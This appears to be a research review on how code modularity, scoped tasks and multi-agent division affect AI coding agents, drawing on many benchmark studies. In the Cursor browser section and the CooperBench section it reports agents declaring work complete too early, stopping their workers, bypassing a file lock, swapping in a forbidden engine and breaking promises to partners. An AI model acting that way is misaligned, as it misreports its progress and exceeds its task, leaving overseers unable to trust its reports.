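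Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times each on cleaner and messier code, for 660 runs. The instructions described what the program should do without naming any files, and hidden tests checked its external behavior. Agents passed 91.3% of these tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so cleanliness made no visible difference to correctness. On the cleaner code, they read 7.1% fewer tokens, produced 8.5% fewer, and returned 34% less often to files they had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret these returns as a sign of uncertainty about the edit.

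The averages conceal a difference between kinds of task:

| Tasks | Number | Hidden tests passed | Input tokens | Files read | Returns to edited files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work across several modules | 14 | −2.6 points | −10.7% | −0.6% | −50.8% |
| Work in one dense function or class | 13 | +0.1 points | +1.8% | +11.2% | −20.2% |
| Controls, where the code was the same on both sides | 6 | 0.0 points | +3.8% | +2.0% | −75.0% |

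*Change on the cleaner side compared with the messier side.*

Nearly all the reduction came from the multi-module tasks. In the dense code, the cleanup had mostly moved the complexity into more, smaller functions, so agents had more places to visit. The 75% fall in the control tasks comes from only three returns to files in a single task.

In one task on the public project commons-bcel, a library for working with compiled Java programs, agents had to add a note to the library's printed output. The messier version of the code handled every type of instruction in two functions of several hundred lines each. The cleaner version had short functions that each passed the work to about ten named helpers. Its files were no smaller, but agents could search for the right helper, and they used 35% fewer input tokens and edited 31% fewer lines than in the messier version.

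In Genie, which manages computing jobs, the task was to limit how many jobs a cluster could run at once. The clean-up had added helper functions around the launch code without simplifying the central logic. Agents used 8% more input tokens on the cleaner version because it had more code around the logic they needed. Extracting functions is therefore not an improvement in itself.

The token savings are also less certain than they look from the averages. Excluding the control tasks, agents used fewer input tokens on the cleaner code in 16 tasks and more in 11. If cleanliness had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 44% of the time. Across ten identical runs, the highest input token count was typically two and a half times the lowest, and token use in the control tasks differed by 3.8% with no difference in the code to explain it. The drop in how often agents returned to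 files they had edited is more convincing because it occurred in all six pairs.

Comments could also have explained the saving, because the clean-up and degradation had changed them too. Trivedi and Schmitt evened out the comments in four pairs and ran the tasks again. The saving remained, and in one pair agents went from using 1.2% more input tokens on the cleaner code to using 18% fewer.

### Why this isn't a test of modularity

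The two sides of each pair had the same architecture and equivalent existing tests. Apart from a few cases where the degrading agents merged modules into one file, even the multi-module tasks crossed the same module boundaries on both sides. The study therefore can't show what happens when a design decision is hidden in one module or spread over nine, or whether good structure can make up for weak tests.

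The result on correctness is narrow in other ways. Agents already passed more than 90% of the hidden tests on messy code, which left little room for improvement. Each run was a single task on fresh code, so agents never had to build on an earlier awkward edit. Trivedi and Schmitt also didn't check whether agents had broken the projects' existing tests, so they couldn't detect the spreading damage that boundaries are supposed to prevent. The study is good evidence that untidy code alone doesn't stop a capable agent from finishing a short task, but it provides very little evidence about whether that agent could work unsupervised for a week.

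### Code-health scores and broken tests

Another group of studies uses CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that the company CodeScene calculates from flaws such as deep nesting and duplicated code. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, some of whom work at CodeScene, asked models to refactor short Python programs from coding competitions. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, so if a program then failed its tests, the model had broken it.

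| Model | Broke healthy code (score 9 or more) | Broke unhealthy code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0, the weakest | 53.5% | 62.8% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-Coder, the best medium-sized model | 19.3% | 27.8% | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 0.83 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% | 0.73 |

All five medium-sized models broke healthy code significantly less often than unhealthy code. For Sonnet and Claude Code, the relative difference was about the same as for the weaker models but not statistically significant. They refactored only 1,000 programs instead of 5,000 and broke fewer of them, so their estimates are much less precise and don't show that strong models no longer need healthy code. For Claude Code, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 59% lower risk on healthy code to a 31% higher one. Claude Code also mostly made cautious changes, such as renaming variables,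 and the researchers had prevented it from running commands, so it couldn't test its work.

This is the most direct evidence linking code quality to how often AI breaks code, but it too concerns tidiness. Each program was a single file of 60 to 120 lines, so the models had no module boundaries to cross. The score also poorly predicted whether a model would break a particular program.

The evidence from real projects is about token use. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had agents review and fix 465 pull requests written by other agents. They registered their main hypothesis before the analysis. For each of three models, one extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, after allowing for the size of the change. The association disappeared once they also allowed for file size. They attribute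 this to unhealthy files tending to be long and so taking more reading. They didn't assess whether the reviews or fixes were correct.

Patel and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written code, and their regression suggests caring more about interfaces than tidiness. Complexity explained little. But among cases where the next task succeeded on only one version, the odds that it was the human version were 1.83 times as high when the agent's code checked inputs or handled errors differently from the human's. Callers depend on such behaviour even when the interface doesn't specify it. However, an AI judge could trace only about a fifth of the failures to such a difference.

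### When a change crosses a boundary

Popular benchmarks rarely test the boundaries between modules. *SWE-bench Verified*, a widely used set of real Python issues, mostly involves small local fixes. *RepoMirage* (2026) found that GPT-5 opened no more than three files in 88% of the issues it resolved, and only one file in 54%. Boundaries matter more in larger jobs. *RepoRescue* (2026), in which agents repaired whole projects that had stopped working with newer software, found that difficulty depended partly on repository size, but more clearly on whether a repair had to keep assumptions consistent across files.

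*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied changes that cross the boundary between repositories, the firmest boundary most programmers work with. Each of its 120 tasks is a real bug fix or feature that needs changes in two or three repositories. In 80% of the tasks, one repository provides something that another uses, such as a service or data format. In the rest, the repositories need the same behaviour, often in different programming languages. A task counts as solved only if every repository passes all its hidden tests.

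The best combination, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 42.5% of the tasks, and the worst of the seven solved 10.8%. Codex got at least one repository right in 83% of tasks. An unsupervised run could therefore easily switch one part of a system to a new data format while another part still uses the old one.

Much of this low success rate may come from having to get several repositories right at once. In the two-repository tasks, Codex got 63% of individual repositories right. If successes were independent, it would get both right in 40% of tasks, and it did so in 43%. For the 13 three-repository tasks, the same calculation gives 30%, and Codex solved 38%. These figures don't show that coordinating across repositories lowers the success rate further, although coordination may be one reason a single repository fails.

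In 38% of its failures, Codex didn't recognise that a repository needed a change. In 59%, it changed every necessary repository but got something wrong. One task involved two programs from Sentry, an error-monitoring company, that had to exchange structured information about an error. The agent made both programs use a plain string instead. Its tests used strings too, so they passed even though the interface was wrong.

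Wang and colleagues also tried giving each repository a separate run, using the 89 tasks whose instructions made sense either way. Success on bug fixes rose from 34% to 45%, while success on features fell from 43% to 32%. Separate runs succeeded in 60% of the repositories that the joint run had neglected, but in only 9% of those where it had tried and failed. For features, an agent often needed to see the other repository. In a task on the automation tool Ansible, the joint run used one repository's code as a guide to the other, while a separate run made wrong assumptions about the repository it couldn't see and produced incompatible code.

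*WideSWE* suggests that a boundary in the code helps an agent only while the work stays on one side of it. Before an unsupervised run, it's therefore more useful to ask how many modules the requested change will touch than how modular the codebase is in general. The paper isn't evidence against modular code, because Wang and colleagues deliberately selected changes that crossed existing boundaries and didn't include the same changes inside a single repository for comparison.

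### An experiment that would isolate modularity

No study described here varies module boundaries while keeping everything else the same. A direct test could extend the minimal-pair method by using two versions of each program with the same behaviour, about the same length, and similar SonarQube and CodeHealth scores. One version would hide each major design decision in one module, and the other would spread it over several, as in Parnas's two designs. Private or newly written programs would be best, so that the model wouldn't have seen the original structure in training.

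The choice of tasks could decide the result, since any design looks good if researchers test only the changes it was built to handle. They should settle both designs before choosing the changes, and take the changes from a real project's later history or from people who haven't seen the code. Some changes should be equally local in both versions, like a new input format in Parnas's example. If agents also did better on those in the well-structured version, something other than the module boundaries would be responsible.

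Agents would make these changes in chains of about twenty, starting each one in a fresh context and building on their own earlier code. Hidden tests would check the new behaviour and everything that had worked before. In half the chains on each version, agents would also get a strong visible test suite. Comparing the two halves would show whether boundaries still help when tests catch most mistakes or matter mainly when tests are weak.

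The experiment would need to be large. Suppose modular code cut the chance of an error per change from 4% to 2%. Researchers would need about 1,140 changes on each version, or 57 chains of twenty, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Measuring the difference separately with strong and weak tests would double the number of changes needed, and the number would rise further because errors cluster within chains.

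## What long agent runs do to a codebase's structure

Even if module boundaries make an agent's changes safer, they help only while they last, and in an unsupervised run the agent has to maintain them. Each shortcut that the tests don't catch leaves the next agent with a slightly less modular program.

### Agents extending their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures how code changes over 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and the code it has written so far, but not its earlier conversation or the tests. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design and has to build on it at later checkpoints.

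In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching Python code. Later it has to add support for JavaScript and C++, then patterns that match code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the program at the start has a lot to rewrite later.

Orlanski and colleagues' main measure is based on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop adds 1. They give every function a mass, and define structural erosion as the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

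mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and ten functions of 25 lines with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 160 and the others 20 each, so erosion is 160/360, or 44%. A new feature needs 44 lines and six branches. Erosion rises to 57% if the agent adds them to the large function, and falls to 39% if it puts them in a separate function.

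The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In a program called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, raising its complexity from 13 to 92. The agent wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options and never wrote a shared helper.

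The agents also struggled to write correct programs. None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, at only 14.8% of checkpoints. Without the earlier tests, the figure was 28.1%.

### The comparison with human-maintained code

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits (saved sets of changes) from each project's history.

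| | Agents | Human-maintained projects |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

*The last figure for human-maintained projects is a median. A step is one checkpoint for agents and one sampled commit for people.*

Erosion differed little with a project's popularity, averaging 0.33 in hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars and 0.37 in projects with over 10,000.

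The growth rates are hard to compare because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while the work between two sampled commits could be anything from a one-line fix to a year of development. The difference in levels is more convincing, but the agents' programs were new, and many of the human projects had been tidied for years. A fairer comparison would have people solve the same 36 problems under the same conditions.

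Agents write much tidier code when asked to. A prompt listing wasteful patterns to avoid cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average. But erosion generally still rose over the checkpoints with such prompts, and the share of checkpoints at which GPT-5.5 passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Some of that drop may be luck, because the figures without the prompt came from each model's best run.

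The existing design may also limit what a prompt can do. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) tested four sets of instructions on two architectures and found that instructions alone changed the structure of only one. An AI reviewer that considered how well the code's parts belonged together changed both.

### Respecting a design that already exists

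In SlopCodeBench, the agent designs the program itself. In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems respect a design already in the code. They wrote 21 small C++ projects, each with a change request that the AI could satisfy either by following the existing design or by taking a shortcut. Hidden tests check the behaviour, and a separate hidden check looks for the shortcut.

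One project already has code that validates and applies search filters, and the AI is asked to let users type a filter on a single line. The AI can pass the typed text to the existing code or write a second validator. Both work, but a second validator duplicates the existing rules.

Zhu and colleagues tested 23 configurations, some with an agent's tools and some where the model only wrote the code. The configurations solved 36.2% of the projects on average, and the best solved 57.1%. In 13.3% of attempts, the code passed every test but failed the structural check. Since only about half of all attempts passed the tests, more than a quarter of those that passed broke the intended design. Success was lowest, at 4.3%, where the task was to keep modules from depending on things they didn't need. But the rates for individual kinds of design problem are rough, because the study had only two or three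 projects for each of the nine kinds, 21 in total.

Some of the checks are also debatable. One task was to write an addition function that handled more and more types of number, and 17 of the 23 configurations wrote a separate one-line version for each type. The check required a single general definition, but the models weren't told this, and four one-line functions are easy to maintain.

Spelling out the design avoids this problem but makes the task harder. In *Constraint Decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the same web service in eight frameworks, under increasingly strict requirements for how to build it. At the strictest level, agents had to separate the code into layers, use a particular database and access it through a particular library. Eight combinations of model and harness passed more than half the test checks without these requirements. With all of them,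 their pass rate fell by an average of 30 percentage points.

Dente and colleagues gave a program a score of zero if it violated the required structure, but scores still fell by 28 points without that rule. Most of the loss therefore came from programs that didn't work properly. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores the most, by an average of 19.3 points, compared with 9.1 for the layered design. An agent can make more mistakes when it has to use a database, whether or not the code is modular, so the 9.1-point drop is a better estimate of the effect of the boundaries between modules. The models were GPT-5.2 and others of about the same age, and current ones may lose less. The main experiment also covered only the initial build, so it didn't test whether the layered programs would have been easier to extend.

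### How well written descriptions match the code

Teams often describe their design to agents in a context file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the agent loads at the start of every session. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) compared these files with the code in 3,346 open-source projects. The context files contained 41,090 claims about where folders and files were, and an estimated 98% were right.

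Rules about which parts of a program may use which were less reliable. Ghimire and Damian could check 184 of them. The code already broke 33 (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first context file. One file banned a library for handling JSON, a common data format, from the project's business code, which already imported it in 107 places.

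These rules seem to describe the design a team wants. A new colleague who noticed the 107 exceptions would ask about them, but an unsupervised agent has to choose between following the instruction and imitating the existing code. Ghimire and Damian leave the question of which it follows to future experiments. In the meantime, a team can remove the contradiction by writing that the ban applies to new code and that the old uses are being phased out.

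It is unclear whether agents break such rules more often than people. New violations appeared in 0.29% of commits with visible signs of an agent and 0.16% of other commits, but there were only 14 violations in total. Ghimire and Damian estimate that a firm answer would require about seven times as many commits.

A program that checks architectural rules may help agents more than a better description of those rules. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment called CodeSpec, the pass rate on complex tasks was 71.8% when executable architecture checks gave feedback during the work, and 43.8% with written specifications.

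### Java projects that adopted agents

The best evidence against structural decline comes from real projects. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) followed 74 open-source Java projects from six months before they adopted coding agents to six months after, and compared them with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of adoption. The study counted architectural smells, which are warning signs in how the parts of a program depend on each other, such as packages that depend on each other in a circle or components that do too many jobs.

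Compared with the other projects, the adopters' code grew by 12.8%, but their number of smells rose by only 1.1% (95% confidence interval about −8% to +11%). Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%. Larsen and Moghaddam warn against calling this an improvement, because the fall came from the extra code and the old problems were still there.

This result is compatible with SlopCodeBench because erosion describes how complexity is spread among functions, while architectural smells concern the dependencies between larger parts, which are closer to Parnas's idea of modularity. Larsen and Moghaddam also cite a study by He and colleagues of 806 projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. Complexity rose by 41% and automatic code warnings by 30%, although much of the rise in warnings kept pace with the code, which grew by 28.6%. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest, but haven't tested, that agents may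 write more complicated code inside modules while mostly respecting the boundaries between them.

It is unclear how far the finding applies to unsupervised runs, because these were established projects whose developers could review or reject what the agents wrote. A project counted as an adopter from the first trace of an agent, such as a context file, so agents may have written little of its code. The analysis tool also ran out of memory on some of the largest projects, where structural problems might matter most. Circular dependencies were so much more common than the other smells that the total mostly reflects them.

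### Telling the agent about complexity as it works

If agents tend to pile code into large functions, the harness can tell them when they are doing it. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, built a tool that works in a cycle:

1. The agent takes a turn that changes at least one file, and the harness saves a copy of the code.
2. The tool measures the complexity of each function the agent has just changed and lists those above 6, worst first.
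3. It reruns the agent's own tests and lists the changed functions that contain new or edited lines no test runs.
4. The harness adds this report to the model's context, with a request to bring the listed functions under the limit and test the missing lines.
5. The agent revises the code or carries on, and the cycle repeats after its next change.

A regular message about quality might change an agent's behaviour even if it contains no measurements. Chapados and colleagues therefore compared five versions: no messages, a reminder without measurements, the complexity report, the test coverage report, and both reports together. They ran these with four models on SlopCodeBench and two other benchmarks. Commit0 asks agents to rebuild Python libraries from specifications, and SWE-EVO asks them to update existing projects to the next release.

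The complexity report greatly reduced erosion on the two benchmarks where agents write most of the code:

| Model | Commit0, reminder only | Change with complexity report | SlopCodeBench, reminder only | Change with complexity report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.25 | −0.12 | 0.43 | −0.43 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.23 | −0.12 | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
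| GPT-6 Luna | 0.31 | −0.27 | 0.70 | −0.69 |

On SWE-EVO, erosion fell by only a few thousandths, because most of the code in those projects was there before the agent arrived.

For Haiku on SlopCodeBench, the reminder accounted for most of the reduction in erosion. It lowered erosion by 0.38 before the agent saw any measurements, so Haiku's erosion was about 0.43 when it got no messages. Luna's was above 0.8. These newer models, though small, therefore still write heavily eroded code by default. The coverage report alone didn't reduce erosion anywhere, and on SlopCodeBench it increased erosion for three of the four models.

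The near-zero erosion on SlopCodeBench overstates how much the code's structure improved. The report sets a complexity limit of 6 per function, and erosion counts only functions above 10, so an agent that stays within the limit scores zero by definition. An agent can meet the limit by splitting a large function into pieces without simplifying anything. To test for this, Chapados and colleagues merged helper functions that were used only once back into their callers. For the three models other than Haiku, only 8 to 18% of the reduction remained on SlopCodeBench, and 3 to 46% on Commit0.

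Some of the simplification was real. On SlopCodeBench, total branching fell by 14 to 21% for those three models, and duplication and other wasteful code also declined. On Commit0, branching barely changed for DeepSeek and GLM. Splitting functions may still help a reader, but in Trivedi and Schmitt's minimal pairs it sometimes only gave agents more places to visit.

The reports had no clear effect on whether the programs worked. With both reports, agents' pass rate on the hidden tests was 3.1 points higher on Commit0 than with the reminder (95% confidence interval −0.1 to +6.3) and 1.7 points lower on SlopCodeBench (−3.6 to +0.1). When Chapados and colleagues counted missing results as failures, the SlopCodeBench gap grew to 4.0 points and became statistically significant, so the reports may have slightly lowered the pass rate there.

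### Whether erosion harms agents or people

These results are the best available test of whether erosion makes later work harder for agents, because agents on SlopCodeBench build on their own code for up to eight checkpoints. Removing nearly all the erosion did not raise their scores by the end, as it should have if erosion were a major cause of their failures. The test is imperfect, since much of the reduction in erosion came from splitting functions, but its result agrees with Orlanski and colleagues' analysis. They found that erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.018) and a weak one with its cost (0.167). The number of lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502.

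In short sequences, erosion seems to make agents use some extra tokens, as messy code did in the earlier studies, but not fail much more often. This fits SWE-Maintain's finding that agent code is no worse a starting point than human code if it passes all earlier tests. Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help in much larger programs and longer sequences of changes, and they propose a benchmark with long sequences of change requests to test this. Their expectation is plausible, because an agent can read all of a small program before editing it but has to rely on a large program's structure to know what it can ignore.

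None of these experiments measured how long people take to understand the eroded code, but the erosion is probably a bigger problem for people than for agents. An agent can read forge's 240-line main function in seconds and add an eighth option by copying the pattern of the other seven. A person who takes over after the run has to work out whether the seven pairs of branches really are the same, and covering every independent path through the function would take 92 tests. This matters most in a project with weak tests, where reading the code is the main way to find the agent's mistakes.

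## Scoped tasks and dividing work among agents

Good structure limits how much of a program an agent has to understand before changing it. A scoped task can do the same by stating what the agent may change, what it should work from, and which check must pass for the task to be finished.

### The same request, with and without a scope

Suppose the librarian asks for the grace period like this:

> Make late fees fairer for people who are only a few days late, and update whatever needs updating.

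The agent could halve the daily rate, lower the maximum or forgive the first week, and each would fit the request. It could also rewrite the reminder letters. Only its own judgement tells it when to stop. A scoped version might read:

> Change `late_fee` so that the first three days are free. A book one day late should cost 0 cents, five days late 40 cents, and a hundred days late 500 cents. The old test that expects 60 cents for three days is out of date. Edit only the fee module and its tests, and keep the interface as it is. You have finished when these cases and the rest of the suite pass. If any other file has to change, stop and name it.

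The last sentence is there because the limits may be wrong. If the reminder letters have their own copy of the fee calculation, an agent that stays inside the fee module will leave the letters wrong. Codex sometimes made this kind of mistake on its own in WideSWE, overlooking a repository that needed a change, and a badly drawn scope would force an agent to make it.

Writing a scoped task requires much of the knowledge a supervisor would otherwise use during the run, so some of the supervision happens before the run. This is practical for one fee rule, but for a whole program, someone or something has to divide the job into many such tasks.

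### How scores fall as programs grow

Large programs are where agents most need the help. Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives*, took 522 Python packages, removed the code behind their public interfaces and had 13 models rebuild it, with up to five attempts per module and feedback from running the result. The score is

score = (tests passed − tests an empty package passes) / (tests the original passes − tests an empty package passes)

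A score of 1 means the new package does as well as the original. The models averaged 0.393 on the smallest packages (about 6 modules) and 0.038 on the largest (about 119). The best model's score fell from 0.525 to 0.129.

Agents do much worse on bigger programs, but module count alone can't explain the drop. The size bands also depend on how many tests the original passes, and packages with more modules usually contain more code of every kind. The figures therefore don't show how much of the drop comes from connecting the parts.

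The same study also tried making the parts smaller by giving the models a library of 1,424 ready-made components, each with its own tests. A separate model call adapted each component, with information only about where the component had to fit and which interfaces it had to connect to. On the largest packages, the best model's score rose from 0.129 to 0.338, but only to 0.221 when the library excluded components from the project being rebuilt.

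A small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, could take over adaptation and failure diagnosis while keeping 95% of the overall score. Replacing the main model with the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2 cut the score by about half. Narrow tasks seem to need a less capable model than choosing and connecting them does, although the ready-made code already handled much of the work in this case.

### Why division should help and what it costs

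An agent given one part of a job starts with an empty context window and can fill it with what that part needs. Several agents can work at the same time and can have different roles, like the builder and the bug-finder in the harness for the game maker.

Against this, two agents may solve the same problem twice, or edit the same code in incompatible ways. Someone also has to join the parts and test the whole, and that work is hard to share. If a share *s* of the job has to happen one step at a time, *n* agents can speed it up by at most

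speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a fifth of the work has to be done in sequence, 16 agents can finish the job 4 times as fast as one agent. Even with unlimited agents, it can't go more than 5 times as fast.

The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of agents. Among *n* workers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 16 workers make 120 pairs that might have to agree on something. Boundaries can remove most of them. If the workers form four groups of four, and the groups only have to agree on the interfaces between them, there are 24 pairs of workers within groups and 6 pairs of groups, or 30 in all. Carlini's 16 compiler agents needed almost no coordination while each had a different fault to fix. On the Linux kernel, giving each agent a different fault required GCC's help.

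Version control detects when two agents edit the same lines, but misses many other conflicts. Suppose one agent makes `late_fee` return dollars while another adds a letter that treats the result as cents. The two changes merge cleanly, but the letter shows the wrong amount. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) gives a similar example with a renamed field and treats the problem as one of scheduling. Each task declares in advance what it will touch, only tasks that don't overlap run together, and a change to an interface merges before any work that uses it. The schedule depends on accurate declarations and on agents sticking to them. It also helps most when the parts depend little on each other. *Claim Plane* (2026) cites Co-Coder, a system that divides work along a program's dependencies, with reported gains in accuracy, cost and time when few dependencies cross from one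 agent to another.

### CooperBench: two agents on overlapping features

A second agent can make the result worse when the work is poorly divided. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) has 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same code. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features.

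In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of that drop may occur because each extra agent adds another part that has to work. If each part succeeds 82.8% of the time, as the two-agent result implies, all three parts would work 57% of the time and all four 47%. The actual success rates were 10 and 17 points lower.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Messaging reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the success rate. Pairs that exchanged a plan in the first message had conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, and naming exact files and lines also helped. But one pair that agreed on who would edit which lines still failed, because the two agents never discussed what values their code should use. In 42% of the 50 failed runs that Khatua and colleagues read closely, the main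 cause was that an agent received its partner's plan and then carried on as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. In another 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised.

CooperBench is designed to be a hard test of teamwork. The two features in each task touch the same code, and in 77% of the tasks even the researchers' own solutions conflict. A sensible planner would give both features to one agent or schedule them one after the other.

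Better organisation can remove the penalty. *Relic* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the feature pairs. One agent completed 26. Two agents completed 13 with the original set-up and 28 with Relic's, in which each agent owned a feature. The difference between 28 and 26 could easily be chance, so two agents did not clearly do better than one.

### Cursor's attempts to organise hundreds of agents

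Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, ran into the same difficulties while trying to have agents write a web browser. Cursor engineer Wilson Lin describes the attempts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and a follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*.

Lin began with a single agent, which wrote a plan and was repeatedly prompted to continue. It lost track of the work and announced success far too early. Lin then tried many agents of equal rank. They coordinated through a shared file, where each checked what the others were doing and claimed a task. A lock let only one agent edit the file at a time. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or edited the file without it, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Lin replaced the lock with a rule that an edit fails if the file has changed since the agent last read it. That was more robust, but the agents still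 made small, safe changes, and none took charge of a difficult task.

The next design gave agents separate roles. Planners explored the code, created tasks, and could start other planners for particular areas. Workers each completed one task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. According to Lin's first post, this system wrote more than a million lines of browser code in close to a week.

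The follow-up describes more changes, but the two posts don't make clear which version did most of the work. In one version, a single lead agent planned, supervised, reviewed and merged. It took on too much, and began stopping its workers, doing their tasks itself and declaring the job complete too soon. In the final version, the planners write no code. Each worker has its own copy of the project and returns its changes with a report that includes any doubts and departures from the task. Lin removed the judge to keep the system simple. Lin also removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

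In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview with Willison (2026), Lin said that about 2,000 agents were running at once at the peak. Most changes still merged without conflict because the planners gave out work that didn't overlap.

Lin also let workers submit code with small errors. When every submission had to be perfect, a single typo could stop the whole system, and many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Blocking every change that fails a test is safer for a lone agent, but it can do more harm than good when hundreds of agents share one branch. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and steady, though the posts give no figure, and recommends a separate branch that an agent regularly repairs before a release.

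### What the browser could do

The browser, called FastRender, could load pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably. It couldn't run JavaScript, the language behind most interactive pages, because an agent had disabled it while other agents worked on that part. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, compiled the browser and found Google's home page and his own blog legible and mostly correct. The Google buttons had the wrong style, a huge plus sign appeared near one of them, and a closing quotation mark on the blog was repeated several times. When Cursor announced the project, its continuous integration checks were failing and it had no build instructions. Cursor seems to have fixed both within days.

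Critics also disputed the claim that the agents had built the browser from scratch. The agents had used an outside library, Taffy, for part of the page layout, which is central to a browser. One agent had added a ready-made JavaScript engine instead of waiting for others to finish the browser's own. Lin blamed the instructions, which had not specified the allowed libraries, and those for a later run listed the forbidden ones. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) quotes the blogger Stefan Todoran, who found that the agents' planning documents used two existing browser projects, Servo and Chromium, as guides.

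Software Improvement Group, which sells tools for analysing code, gave Cursor's FastRender browser 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems it has seen. It gave the architecture 2.1 because the parts depended heavily on each other. The analysis didn't test how well the browser displays pages, and Cursor never meant it for real use. But the low architecture score suggests that a lack of merge conflicts is poor evidence of modular code, because planners can keep agents out of each other's files even when those files are tightly coupled.

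Lin's account supports this. The first version's architecture couldn't grow into a full browser, which Lin blamed on the original specification. In a later run, the agents divided one large program into many self-contained packages. The code was badly broken for a few days and then recovered. Agents spent much less time waiting for code to compile, and the system got several times as much done. So modular code helped the agents work in parallel, though Lin didn't measure whether they also made fewer mistakes.

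People could stop a run once it had started, but they couldn't steer it. The runs were unsupervised in that sense, though Lin's team studied the logs and rewrote the instructions between runs. Another run moved part of Cursor's own product from one web framework to another over three weeks. The result passed CI, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

### Subagents in ordinary products

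Most programmers encounter this division of work on a smaller scale, through products such as Codex and Claude Code that let an agent start subagents. Each subagent does one part of the task in its own context window. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three such products on 354 tasks, with and without subagents. Overall, the products used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens with subagents as without them.

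They did not raise any agent's success rate on small fixes to existing projects. Claude Code's rate fell from 83% to 59% and Kimi Code's from 77% to 59%, while Codex stayed at 71%. On writing a whole Python library from a specification, Codex rose from 35% to 58% and Claude Code from 58% to 65%, but Kimi Code fell from 58% to 46%. The sample had only 26 libraries, so these changes amount to between two and six tasks per agent.

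In one run, Kimi Code never reached integration. It had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, the main agent gave 22 commands to 20 subagents and waited for all of them, assuming they had two hours. The deadline cut off 18 of them. The main agent never tested the combined program, which passed 92 of its 440 tests.

### A small gain for three times the cost

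*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, by Lyu, Yin and Zhang, examines more closely what the extra agents contribute. Its main comparison is between Codex working alone and Codex allowed to use subagents. The tasks were to write 30 libraries from specifications in the NL2Repo benchmark and to recreate 30 programs from ProgramBench, where an agent can run the original program but not read its code. The score is the average share of hidden tests passed, which is more lenient than ProgramBench's own rule that a program must pass every test to count.

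| Benchmark and model | One agent | With subagents | Gain in points | Cost compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 2.9 | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 1.2 | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 1.5 | 3.1 times |
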